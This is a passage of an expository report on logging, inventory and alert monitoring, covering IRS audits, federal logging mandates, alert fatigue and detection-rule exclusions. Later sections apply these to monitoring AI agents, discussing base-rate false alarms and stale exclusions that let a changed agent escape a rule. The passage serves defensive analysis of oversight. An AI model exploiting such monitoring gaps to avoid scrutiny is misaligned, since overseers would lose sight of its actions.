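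In July 2026 MCP's maintainers released a revision that broke existing software. Until then, an AI agent opened a session with a tool's server and kept it for later requests. Now every request must carry all the information the server needs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, expected simple lookup tools to need only modest updates, but told developers of tools with sessions or long-running tasks to plan for a broader migration. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported that advertising technology companies were having to rebuild their servers. A change to a shared standard can affect every translator that uses it, which in the earlier example means all 34. The maintainers have since promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which spreads out the work.

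The same revision made oversight easier by putting the tool's name in the outer header of requests sent over the web, so a gateway can allow or refuse a request without reading its contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers also began retiring MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, so somebody has to set up a separate system to keep records.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for AI agents that give work to one another. Each agent publishes an agent card describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to send it tasks. Without a standard, connecting ten agent frameworks to one another would take 45 integrations, one for each pair, whereas with A2A each framework needs only one. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in finance and supply chains who had this problem, and attributes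 the cost to the integrations between agents rather than the agents themselves. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, and more than 150 organizations back the standard.

A company that uses A2A to delegate a task to a supplier's AI agent can record what it asked for and what came back, but A2A does not describe what the supplier's agent does inside its own process. The company would need some other arrangement to learn which tools that agent used.

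### What the standards leave out

Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) lists what else a control plane would need. OpenTelemetry's conventions can record what happened during an AI agent's work, but not which business policy applied to it. There is also no mature standard for an identity that stays with an AI agent from development into daily use and lists its model, tools, permissions and spending limit. Decisions have no common format for being sent back either, so if an administrator withdraws an AI agent's access to a tool, there is no standard way to tell every other platform to enforce that. Forrester expects companies to build these links by hand for now.

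This is the 92-connector case from the earlier arithmetic. The standards are most developed for using tools and reporting activity, and least developed for changing what an AI agent may do and for stopping it. SNMP had a similar imbalance. Despite these gaps, 40% of the 47 vendors Forrester polled in February 2026 said customers were already making formal requests for a control plane or something like it.

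Montenegro (2026), an analyst, argues in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* that the missing standards may never arrive. MCP and A2A spread because all the big platforms gained from letting AI agents communicate and none had to give anything up. But a catalog of a customer's AI agents, with their permissions and audit records, makes it harder for the customer to leave, so a platform would give something up by standardizing it. Montenegro's evidence is that two incompatible open standards for controlling AI agents, with the same initials, appeared within a week of each other in mid-2026. One came from the start-up Zenity and the other from Microsoft.

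Rival standards at the start are weak evidence, since IBM merged its own protocol for communication between AI agents into A2A in August 2025. Montenegro's point about the commercial incentive is more convincing. As an exception, Montenegro allows that regulators could require compatibility, as compliance rules helped to do for the standards behind shared logins.

### Can AI write the connectors?

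All these costs date from when people wrote connectors by hand. AI coding tools are now good at this kind of programming, and OpenTelemetry is trying them on its backlog. Its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that study a framework, propose a plan for connecting it and write the code. A program called Weaver checks the resulting data against the conventions, and engineers review both the plan and the code. The task suits automation because there is a written standard to follow and a quick way to test the result.

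Researchers have had success with logs too. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) used an AI model to write parsers and the code that converts their output to OCSF. Luo and colleagues built a system that doesn't need permanent parsers. An analyst asks a question in ordinary language, and a model writes a program to search the raw logs for the answer. They tested it on 133 questions about five kinds of log. On the complex questions, the system's average error rate was 0.10, compared with 0.34 for scripts like those an analyst might write in under ten minutes. On simple searches, the two did about equally well.

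These results came from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so today's results would probably be better. Even so, an error rate of 0.10 is easier to accept in an investigation, where an analyst can question a strange answer, than in a detection rule that runs unattended for a year.

Checking is harder to automate. Groves warns that AI coding tools copy the most common code, and most existing OpenTelemetry code for AI follows the outdated conventions, so developers have to give the tools the current documentation. Weaver can catch an outdated field name, but it would probably not catch a plausible but false number in a correctly named field. Somebody would have to compare that number with an independent record, such as the model supplier's invoice.

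Cheaper code would also reduce only part of the total. Suppose a framework cost $1 million to buy and $9 million to plan, install and run, including $3 million to write and repair connectors. If AI cut that $3 million by 90%, the total would fall from $10 million to $7.3 million. That is a large saving, but the purchase would still be only about 14% of the total. The $3 million is a guess, and the saving would be greater if connectors took up more of the budget.

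AI coding tools could make the biggest difference to systems that vendors never covered, such as a company's own applications, which used to need custom connectors that few people knew how to maintain. The tools should help less with authorization, which means deciding who may use what. MCP's maintainers say developers spend most of their integration time on it. An AI model can write the login code in minutes, but someone still has to decide which systems an AI agent may enter and get the people who run them to agree. Faster programming would not have helped Norsk Hydro's headquarters make its oil partners adopt its standard software.

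## How much of an organization did the central system see?

The IRS is a useful case for judging what an organization got for this work, because auditors have periodically counted what its central systems could reach since 2003. The counts span twenty years and two kinds of central system, first Tivoli and then the collection of security logs. One tax agency can't represent every large organization, and auditors look for faults. The US government also set logging targets for its other civilian agencies, which allows some comparison.

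### How many computers Tivoli could reach

The IRS used Tivoli to send software updates and security patches to its employees' computers and to list what was on them. In April 2003 Tivoli could connect to 60% of the computers. By early 2005 the IRS put the figure at 95%, according to *Progress Has Been Made in Using the Tivoli® Software Suite* (2005), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. TIGTA credited the increase mostly to procedures the IRS had adopted since 2003.

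Tivoli reached 78,925 of 131,488 computers (60%) in 2003 and 98,545 of 104,147 (95%) in 2005. It gained about 19,600 computers while the list shrank by about 27,300, so roughly half of the improvement came from the shorter list. If the missing entries were machines that the IRS had already scrapped, removing them was correct, and the 60% figure had understated Tivoli's coverage.

The 95% also depended on the IRS counting a computer as connected if Tivoli had reached it at any time in the past 30 days. TIGTA thought one week was more realistic, since a worm can spread through a network in much less than a month. In any given week, Tivoli could not reach 18% of the IRS's computers, about 18,750, including those that had no management agent.

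Each figure suits a different purpose. A computer that last responded three weeks ago probably still exists, which is good enough for an equipment count, but it won't receive an urgent patch today. AI agents would need a much shorter window than either. Some finish their work in minutes, so a catalog that checked once a week could list agents that had stopped days ago and miss others that had started and finished between checks.

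Some of the unreachable computers were switched off or in storage as emergency spares. Tivoli still listed them as in service because nobody had told the Tivoli team. Installers used different versions of the script that set up the management agent, or no script at all. The team also lacked administrator rights on some machines, so it could not repair their connections.

The team had no access to the restricted networks of Appeals, Chief Counsel and Criminal Investigation. It depended on those offices to keep their own computers connected, which TIGTA noted might not be their highest priority. The blind spots included the agency's lawyers and criminal investigators, who presumably handle some of its most sensitive files.

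No one was officially responsible for finding computers that had no management agent. The Tivoli team wrote a program to look for them by scanning the servers that manage Windows accounts, but the program could not distinguish a working computer from an account inactive for years.

### How many updates arrived

Computers that Tivoli could reach did not always get their updates. In April 2003, 44% of the IRS's software deliveries through Tivoli succeeded. From July 2003 to May 2005, 77% of about 4.8 million attempts succeeded.

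The most important deliveries succeeded less often than average. From January to May 2005, Microsoft patches succeeded 67% of the time, and updates to the standard set of software on every employee's computer succeeded 54% of the time. Their combined success rate was 62%, compared with 81% for all other deliveries.

TIGTA partly blamed the size of the packages. The IRS often bundled several updates together, and if one failed, the whole package failed. If each update installed correctly on 95% of computers and failures were independent, a package of ten would succeed on 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of computers. In practice, one patch reached 86% of its 70,000 targets, while a batch sent on April 15, 2005 succeeded in 39% of about 38,000 attempts.

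The IRS had no formal procedures for preparing these packages or sending them in an emergency. In May 2004 the Sasser worm, which spread from one Windows computer to another, got into its network. An error in the IRS's distribution program helped the worm spread, and the agency lost an estimated $50 million in productivity. TIGTA thought formal procedures might have prevented the error.

### Two lists that did not match

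Every week, Tivoli compared the computers it knew about with the IRS's official equipment database. From March to May 2005, an average of more than 8,300 computers, about 8% of the total, appeared in one list but not the other.

Nonstandard names caused much of the trouble. The IRS naming standard required each computer's name to include details such as its location, machine type and bar code. Of the computers that Tivoli found but the database lacked, 36% had names that broke the standard, so staff might not have had the details they needed to find the matching record. Staff tried to resolve the mismatches but gave up, partly because nobody was formally responsible for the work.

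In some of these cases, Tivoli had probably found real computers that were missing from the IRS's official database, but nobody followed up on what it found. TIGTA concluded that the database was likely incomplete.

The IRS made little use of Tivoli's software data either. The system could list the programs on every desktop and laptop, often daily, but nobody outside the team that ran it had formally asked for the information. When the IRS checked one product, a report reader called Monarch, Tivoli showed it on 494 computers. The agency could document only 142 licenses, though it had bought some others without keeping the paperwork.

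TIGTA's *The Enterprise Systems Management Program Is Making Progress to Improve Service Delivery* (2008) describes an IRS project to list all of its management tools and put them under one team. In April 2008 the list had 240 tools, even though the IRS had bought a framework to manage its computers from one place. For 47% of the tools, the IRS did not know how many licenses it owned, how many it was using, or both.

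Three units outside the main IT department had another 56 tools. All three said they had consulted the department before buying, but units could still buy a tool without the central team's knowledge. In November 2007, the project's manager had asked for a rule requiring the team's approval, but the request was still under review at the time of the audit.

Oversight of the project was just as unclear. Its managers said that another group supervised it under a verbal agreement with a director who had since retired. That group said a committee was in charge. The committee's minutes for 15 months mentioned the project once, when the committee ranked a funding request for it 13th.

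Money for contractors ran out in July 2007, and TIGTA calculated that the IRS later spent $491,952 to familiarize new contractors with the earlier work. After the audit, the IRS disputed this figure and estimated the cost at about a third of it, which TIGTA did not check. TIGTA still judged that the project was making progress.

### Connecting the security logs

The IRS had a legal reason to want complete logs. A 1997 law made it a crime for employees to look through taxpayers' records without authorization, and the IRS has to detect such browsing. In 2010 it set up an office to have its systems send their access records to one central store.

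| Date | Systems sending logs | Systems that should send them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | – | – |
| March 2015 | 32 | 328 | 10% |
| 2020 | 36 | – | – |
| June 2023 | 231 | 356 | 65% |
| September 2023 (the IRS's own figure) | 318 | 319 | 99.7% |

The 2015 figures come from TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Ensure That New Information Systems Deploy With Compliant Audit Trails* (2015). The IRS put the number at 49 rather than 32 because it counted some applications within the same system separately. Investigators had examined logs from 10 of the 32 systems, and only four of the ten had logs good enough to use in cases of unauthorized access. The ten may not have been typical, but if they were, about 13 of the 328 systems, or 4%, were sending usable records.

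The work went slowly because every system needed a document defining how its records would fill the fields in the central store, the kind of connection work described in the previous section. The IRS estimated that each document took the central staff about 53 working days, not counting the time of the people who ran the system. At that rate, documents for the 296 unconnected systems would have taken nearly 16,000 working days, or more than 60 years for one person. The IRS did not expect to finish until 2027.

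New systems kept adding to the backlog. IRS rules required any system that needed a logging plan to have the plan working before the system went into use. TIGTA looked at 29 recent projects that needed one and found that only two were sending logs, even after several months.

Confusion about who was responsible was part of the problem here too. In 2013 the IRS shifted responsibility for many logging faults from the owners of individual systems to the agency as a whole, to reduce the owners' burden. When the logging office later sent ten owners formal notices of faults, nine missed the 60-day deadline for recording them. Some owners thought recording the faults was the cybersecurity office's job, and one explanation was that the notice "fell through the cracks".

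The count rose by only four systems between 2015 and 2020. In 2021 the IRS began replacing its separate log stores with one cloud repository, and by June 2023 the repository was receiving logs from 231 of 356 systems, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Improved Audit Trail Collection* (2023). Some of the increase may have come from merging the stores. The earlier counts covered only systems that sent logs to the old central store, and others may already have been sending theirs to other stores.

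In its reply to the audit, the IRS said that 37 of the 356 systems had not needed this logging, and that by September 30 it had finished 318 of the remaining 319 and temporarily removed the last, an old system. If all 37 were among the 125 that had not been reporting, the IRS connected 87 systems in about three months, compared with 22 in the eight years to 2020. That pace is possible if much of the work was already under way, and the IRS was also under pressure from the audit. However, TIGTA's fieldwork had ended in August, so the September count is the IRS's own.

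A connected system could also be sending only some of its records. In May 2023 TIGTA compared one day of original logs from seven systems with what had reached the repository. The repository had all the records from four systems but was missing 2%, 47% and 51% of the records from the other three. Those three belonged to one family of applications. When the family moved to the new repository, staff failed to set up 10 of its 25 log servers to forward their data, and the gap lasted nine months.

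The IRS did not check whether all the log entries the systems recorded had arrived. It had called this kind of check difficult for Tivoli in its privacy assessment 18 years earlier, in 2005. A sample of seven systems is too small to give a rate for the whole agency, but a count of connected systems would have included all three with incomplete logs.

Inconsistent names also caused problems for the auditors. The logging office built its list of systems from three other inventories. TIGTA could not match that list against one of the three because the same system could have different names, as with the computers in 2005. It then investigated 10 of the 85 systems with mismatched names. Four were missing from the logging program and were sending nothing. Of the other six, one was reporting under another name, three were parts of larger systems that reported for them, one produced no logs, and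 one was not yet in use.

A mismatch can therefore mean a real gap or nothing, and somebody has to investigate each one. AI agents could easily have the same problem, because an agent might have one name in its developer's catalog, another in the login system and a third in the records of the tools it uses.

TIGTA's *Annual Assessment of the IRS’s Information Technology Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) repeated the June 2023 count without new testing, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the IRS's 318. It added that, although one of the agency's data warehouses had been sending its logs since August 2022, the tools for viewing them displayed the login fields incorrectly, which made the login data incomplete and unreliable.

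The same assessment shows that better coverage can make an agency look worse. In January 2024, one group of IRS systems had 56,537 unresolved security flaws. Staff attributed the backlog to a new scanning tool that searched more thoroughly than the old one. An agency using the old tool would have reported fewer flaws without being any safer.

### A deadline for every agency

In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that directs how agencies are run, issued M-21-31, a memorandum on logging. It set four levels, from zero ("not effective") to three ("advanced"), and gave agencies two years to reach level three.

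Twenty of 23 civilian agencies missed the deadline, according to *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Of the 23, three had reached level three, three were at level one, and 17 were still at level zero.

Agencies at level zero had made very different amounts of progress, because an agency could not claim a level until all of its systems met the requirements. One official said that his agency had completed 98% of the work for level one and still scored zero. An official at another agency estimated that meeting the requirements would take more than nine years without extra money for contractors. The 17 zeros show that most agencies had not reached level one, but they are very weak evidence of how much logging those agencies were doing.

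The agencies' main explanations were a lack of money and storage. Seventeen cited funding or limited resources, 17 said they needed more storage, and 12 mentioned gaps in their technology or complications with existing systems. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70 to comply. Officials at two of the three agencies that succeeded credited work they had started before the memorandum. The third, the National Science Foundation, had worked closely with its SIEM supplier and upgraded its licenses.

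Compliance was hard even to measure at the IRS, which found 702 separate requirements in the memorandum and had no finished tool for tracking them. In early 2023 its parent department, the Treasury, reported the IRS at level one. The IRS called this a clerical error and said it had already reached level two. By May the Treasury was reporting the IRS at level two, but only for the systems on one official list, and TIGTA could not confirm the rating. That August, GAO placed the Treasury as a whole at level zero.

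### What replaced it

On May 22, 2026, OMB rescinded M-21-31. The new memorandum, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), credits the old one with improving agencies' basic capabilities but says that some requirements "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". OMB's example was keeping vast quantities of logs that had no clear use.

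Agencies must now prioritize logs that help them spot an attack as it happens or investigate it afterward. They report the percentage of their systems at each level, so one neglected system no longer reduces a whole agency's rating to zero. OMB still scores each system strictly. It rates five elements, including the inventory, log collection and alerts, and the lowest rating becomes the system's level.

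The deadlines depended on technical guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other civilian agencies defend their networks. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reported that CISA published the guidance on August 20, 2026. Agencies' logging plans were due 90 days later, on November 18. Agencies have until December 18 to reach level one, February 16, 2027 to reach level two and July 6, 2027 to reach level three.

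According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance centers on whether an agency could use its logs to catch an attack and work out afterward what had happened. That is a more useful test than how much the agency collects. Agencies have 320 days from the guidance to reach level three, and most missed the earlier deadline, which allowed two years. Several years of earlier work and fewer logs to keep should help them. Many will probably still be late, but the new scoring should show by how much.

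### What "Advanced" adds up to

An agency can meet the new targets and still leave large gaps, because each target applies only to what the previous one covered. Take a system with 1,000 devices that only just meets level three, which OMB again calls "Advanced". At least 90% of its devices, or 900, must be in a central inventory. The required logs must be available for at least 90% of those, or 810. The logs must produce alerts for at least 70% of OMB's baseline requirements, such as identifying actions that change somebody's access privileges. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567, or about 57% of full coverage.

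| Level | In the inventory | Logs, as a share of the inventory | Requirements with alerts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | 70% | 50% | Under 50% | Under 18% |
| 2, Intermediate | 80% | 80% | 50–70% | 32–45% |
| 3, Advanced | 90% | 90% | 70% | 57% |
| 4, Optimal | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

The first multiplication follows from OMB's definitions, because OMB measures the logs against the inventory. The second assumes that alerts are equally complete on every device that sends logs, and OMB does not combine the figures this way. Under that assumption, an alert could appear for 57% of all pairs of a device and a requirement.

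The real level of protection could be higher or lower than 57%. It is higher if an agency skipped the least important requirements. If the devices missing from its inventory are old and forgotten, intruders may be most likely to get in through them. Gaps are often concentrated in particular places, as they were in the IRS's restricted offices. An alert that meets a requirement may still miss many of the techniques attackers use.

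Shares like these can be multiplied only if each one is a share of the group before it, and Tivoli's figures for 2005 are not. Tivoli could reach 82% of computers in a given week, and 62% of the most important deliveries succeeded, but the failed deliveries probably included many to computers it couldn't reach. Multiplying the two figures would count those failures twice.

An agent control plane has a similar chain. It covers a share of an organization's AI agents, records a share of those agents' actions, and applies a share of the organization's policies to what it records. If each share were 90%, their product would be 73%, even though each figure would look good on a dashboard.

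The inventory share is the hardest to check because an agency must compare it with a second source, such as a scan of what is connected to its network. M-26-14 points agencies to the federal Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program as a second source.

### The program that counts the devices

The Department of Homeland Security started Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) in 2012, and the program is expected to cost about $10 billion through 2031. Tools on each agency's network report the hardware and software they find to a collection point, which compares them with what the agency expects, such as approved security settings. The results go to a dashboard at the agency, and CISA runs a federal dashboard that can query every agency's dashboard.

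GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) found that CDM was meeting two of its four goals and partly meeting the other two. The first goal it met was reducing agencies' exposure to known flaws and insecure settings, and officials at 22 of 23 agencies said the program had helped with this. The second was improving incident response, and 14 agencies reported an improvement. Of the other nine, at least four were using their own tools instead, as the program allows.

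These are officials' opinions, not a count of prevented attacks. They are still some evidence, because many of the same officials were willing to complain about other things. For example, thirteen agencies cited the rising cost of running the system.

CDM only partly met its goal of giving the government a clear view of its own security. Officials at 21 of the 23 agencies said they had not fully set up the parts that cover network security and data protection, and several were waiting for guidance from CISA. Computers rented from cloud companies were another gap, and five agencies said CDM did not help them manage these at all.

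It also partly met its goal of automating the security reports that agencies must file every year. Four agencies said it had helped, but seven had to correct wrong data by hand, three of them every time.

Sixteen agencies also reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Duplicates can make coverage look higher or lower than it is. Suppose an agency has 1,000 computers and 900 of them send logs, so true coverage is 90%. If 100 of the 900 appear in the inventory twice and both entries look active, coverage appears to be 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%. If the second entries look inactive, it appears to be 900 out of 1,100, or 82%.

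The data problems had persisted since at least 2020, and GAO recommended that CISA set milestones for fixing them. The Department of Homeland Security accepted the recommendation but replied that improving the data was daily upkeep with no completion date. The IRS's experience supports the department's view. In 2005 the IRS promised procedures to resolve its mismatches and make its computer names follow the standard, and in 2023 it again promised to standardize names, this time for whole systems.

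## Why did security monitoring raise more alerts than people could use?

Even if an organization closed all of these gaps and had a complete inventory and every log, people would still have to read the alerts, and there would probably be far too many of them. Better detection software helps less than one might expect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explained why five years before Gartner's analysts coined the term SIEM.

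### Rare events and false alarms

Axelsson starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. If 10,000 people take the test, it will almost certainly detect the one who is sick. But it will also give a positive result for 1% of the 9,999 healthy people, or about 100 of them. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. This surprises people because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is.

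For a security monitor, the equivalent of the disease's rarity is the base rate, the share of all events that really are attacks. The equivalent of the patient's 1% is precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. Precision also depends on the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that raise one. The formula is:

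precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a very good detector. It catches about 10 harmful actions and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so people receive about 1,010 alerts a day, and only 1% of them are true. At ten minutes each, the alerts take 168 hours to review, a day's work for 21 people.

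Catching the last 1% of harmful actions would change almost nothing. The workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Alerts a day | True alerts | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 10 | 1% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 110 | 10 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 3 hours |

Axelsson found the same pattern in a hypothetical office with a few dozen workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But with 100 false alarms a day, the share would fall to 2%. Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

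Judging whole tasks instead of single actions can greatly reduce false alerts, but only if the monitor can use the rest of a task to recognize that an odd-looking action was harmless. Suppose the million actions make up 10,000 tasks, and ten of those contain a harmful action. The base rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the company would get about 10 true alerts and 10 false ones. However, a 0.1% false alarm rate is much harder to achieve for a task of 100 actions, because any one of them could set off the alarm. If each harmless action still had a 0.1% chance of doing so, almost 10% of the tasks would trigger an alert, and the company would be back to about 950 false alerts.

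Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase as fast. That forecast has held up well. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that sort alerts, still names the base rate as a primary driver of alert fatigue. AI agents could worsen alert fatigue in the same way if companies keep giving them more routine work while harmful actions stay rare.

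Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and accuracy among people who must review many alerts, most of them false. In 2000, Axelsson knew of no experiments that had studied it in security staff. But studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would completely distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarizes some of the experiments that have since tested people on security tasks. In one, people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. In another, from 2012, some participants trained with 52% true alarms and others with 12%. Both groups then judged a set of alarms in which 32% were true. The group that had trained with more true alarms caught more of the real threats and raised fewer false alarms. Practice on mostly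 false alarms may therefore teach people to judge alarms badly, even before they are tired. The same could happen to people who approve AI agents' actions one at a time.

### What one SOC received

Security teams rarely let outsiders study their alerts, but the team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois did. The center has more than 17,000 active users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 115.6 million alerts that the center's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022.

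Until August 2020 the monitor raised an average of 134,000 alerts a day. Early in that period there was a wave of scanning by a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that searches for others to hijack. From December 2020, with better-tuned rules, the average was about 24,000. By then the center also had a system that automatically blocked the source of certain alerts, and it handled 45% of them without human help.

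That left 13,764 alerts a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day only on alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one. The true load was higher, because this count covers only network alerts, and security software on individual computers raised others.

Yang and colleagues worked with two of the center's analysts to find out what caused the alerts in the second period. About 49% were correct matches on legitimate activity. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 24% remained unexplained. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%.

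Even that tiny share overstates how visible successful attacks were. All 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one, in which the intruder used a hijacked server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Another attack, in which somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, raised one alert on a day when the monitor raised 24,921.

The center did catch the cryptocurrency miner from that alert. It had written a rule for this kind of activity after its network monitor missed an earlier case. So a narrow rule written for a known problem can work even in a very noisy system. But the monitor raised no useful alert for four of the 11 successful attacks over the four years. Account owners reported two of them, and the center learned of the other two from other people or tools.

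Many of the unhelpful alerts came from the center's own security work. Outside firms hired to test its defenses set off 2.7 million alerts, and failures in the monitor's own logging produced another 2.5 million. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a security team member had set up to test the blocking system but had not documented.

Attempts to reduce the number of alerts also discarded useful information. When an attacker scanned 200 machines, the monitor combined the results into one alert and dropped the list of machines. As a result, Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. They identified more targets from the raw connection logs, but the center deletes those after two years because they take up too much space.

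This was one research center with an unusually open network, so other organizations will have a different mix. For example, a company behind a strict firewall should see fewer failed attacks from outside.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

The many correct but useless alerts help explain a disagreement in the research. Academics had long treated false positives as a central problem for SOCs, but one set of interviews found that SOC staff did not consider them a major issue. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) investigated this disagreement in *99% False Positives* by interviewing 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in Britain.

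The 99% in the title is the estimate of one lead analyst, who added that "we still have to look at them". Figures varied widely in a separate survey of 20 practitioners, where one said that 1 in 100 alerts investigated was a real threat and another said 50 in 200.

The interviewees used "false positive" both for false alarms, in which the tool reports something that did not happen, and for benign triggers, in which it correctly reports something the organization accepts. For example, one rule correctly identifies computers running a version of Java with known flaws. Many companies keep such versions because their older systems need them, so the rule produces many alerts that nobody acts on. Analysts attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. If they are right, a more accurate detector would still produce most of these alerts.

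Some rules were poor. One was triggered by the words "drop table", which in a database command can delete a whole table of data. A customer sold a piece of furniture with that name, so every sale raised an alert about a database attack.

Analysts often needed facts that were not in any log before they could dismiss an alert. Staff at one SOC were puzzled when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, until they realized that people in the customer's country did not work that day. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an unfamiliar company, which the customer had recently bought. An analyst elsewhere described a flood of strange network messages from a newly installed security tool that "nobody had told us" about, even though the networking team sat right beside the analysts.

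This local knowledge also mattered in one of the experiments in *A Controlled Experiment*, where knowing the particular network improved people's decisions more than general security expertise did. It may matter even more for AI agents. If an AI agent deletes 5,000 customer records, it may be malfunctioning, or somebody may have told it to carry out a legal request to erase them. The database's log would look the same in both cases. A monitor that also has access to the agent's instructions has a better chance of telling the two apart, but it may still be unable to determine whether the person who gave them had the authority to do so.

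Incentives also added unhelpful alerts. Some of the SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited were paid to monitor other companies' networks and sort the alerts. Their analysts tended to pass anything suspicious on to the customer, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. The customer then had to sort the alerts itself.

Analysts had more respect for rules they had written themselves to combine several signs of trouble on a particular network. They distrusted products that gave no reason for an alert, because someone then had to work out the reason by hand.

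### The exclusions pile up

When a rule keeps flagging the same harmless activity, the easiest response is to add an exclusion. Rewriting the rule takes time and may not be possible. Deleting it means missing everything else it detects, and security staff can seldom order another department to change its software.

Companies rarely publish their detection rules, because that would reveal what they can't detect. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) therefore studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that feeds many commercial and open-source security products. SigmaHQ keeps every version of every rule, so the study could follow exclusions over nine years.

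One of the rules raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows. Microsoft's Defender antivirus removes and re-creates its tasks when it upgrades, so each upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion to stop this. The exclusion was reasonable, but neither the rule nor the collection includes guidance on when to reconsider it.

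Maintainers made 1,642 changes that added exclusions and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 with fewer. The study estimates that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

These counts come from a program that compares successive versions of each rule. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the program on 48 of the 58 exclusions that could be judged. At that error rate, the true number added would be about 1,360, not 1,642. The ratio is more reliable than either count because similar errors probably affect both.

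Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because nothing reminds people that they exist. Staff usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would lead someone to question it. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the timing of removals. Of the exclusions that maintainers removed, 76% were removed within a year, when people could still remember why they had added them.

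Maintainers also seem not to have prioritized the exclusions that mattered most. Some rules were the only ones in the collection that covered a particular method of attack, yet their exclusions lasted about as long as those on rules with plenty of backup. One broad exclusion carried a note asking whoever installed the rule to replace it with something more specific, but the original had stood unchanged for three and a half years.

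An old exclusion may still be right if the company still runs the backup program it was written for, and the study's data did not cover the networks where people used these rules. SigmaHQ is also not a SOC, and a company's own analysts might remove exclusions more or less often. But a company that copies the rules also copies their exclusions, including those for software it has never owned.

The same habit would be riskier with AI agents, because an agent can change a great deal while keeping its name. Suppose a company excludes its purchasing agent from a rule about large file transfers because the agent regularly downloads suppliers' catalogs. A year later the company gives the agent a new model and access to the payroll system, and the exclusion still applies. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving exclusions an expiry or review date. For AI agents, it would also make sense for an exclusion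 to lapse whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions change.

### Many alerts, but few kinds of attack

A SIEM can raise thousands of alerts a day and still have no rule for most kinds of attack. The usual measure of this coverage is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of about 200 attack techniques. CardinalOps, which sells software for improving detection rules, has compared SIEMs with the catalog in annual reports.

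The coverage it found has changed little. It was 20% in 2022 (BetaNews, *Enterprise SIEMs fall short on detecting attacks*, 2022) and 24% in 2023 (Goldman, 2023). It was 19%, or 38 of 201 techniques, in 2024 (Alger, *Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK tactics are covered by SIEMs*, 2024) and 21% in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*). The catalog of techniques and the set of SIEMs changed between reports, so the small differences probably mean little.

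These data come from CardinalOps, a vendor that benefits commercially from low coverage. After an earlier study, its chief technology officer told Security Magazine that the research confirmed "the truly poor efficacy of the average SIEM deployment". The percentage also treats every technique as equally important and leaves out attacks that a company's other security products would catch. Yet coverage of the ten most common techniques was not much better, at four out of ten in 2025. In addition, 13% of the rules were broken, down from about 18% the year before.

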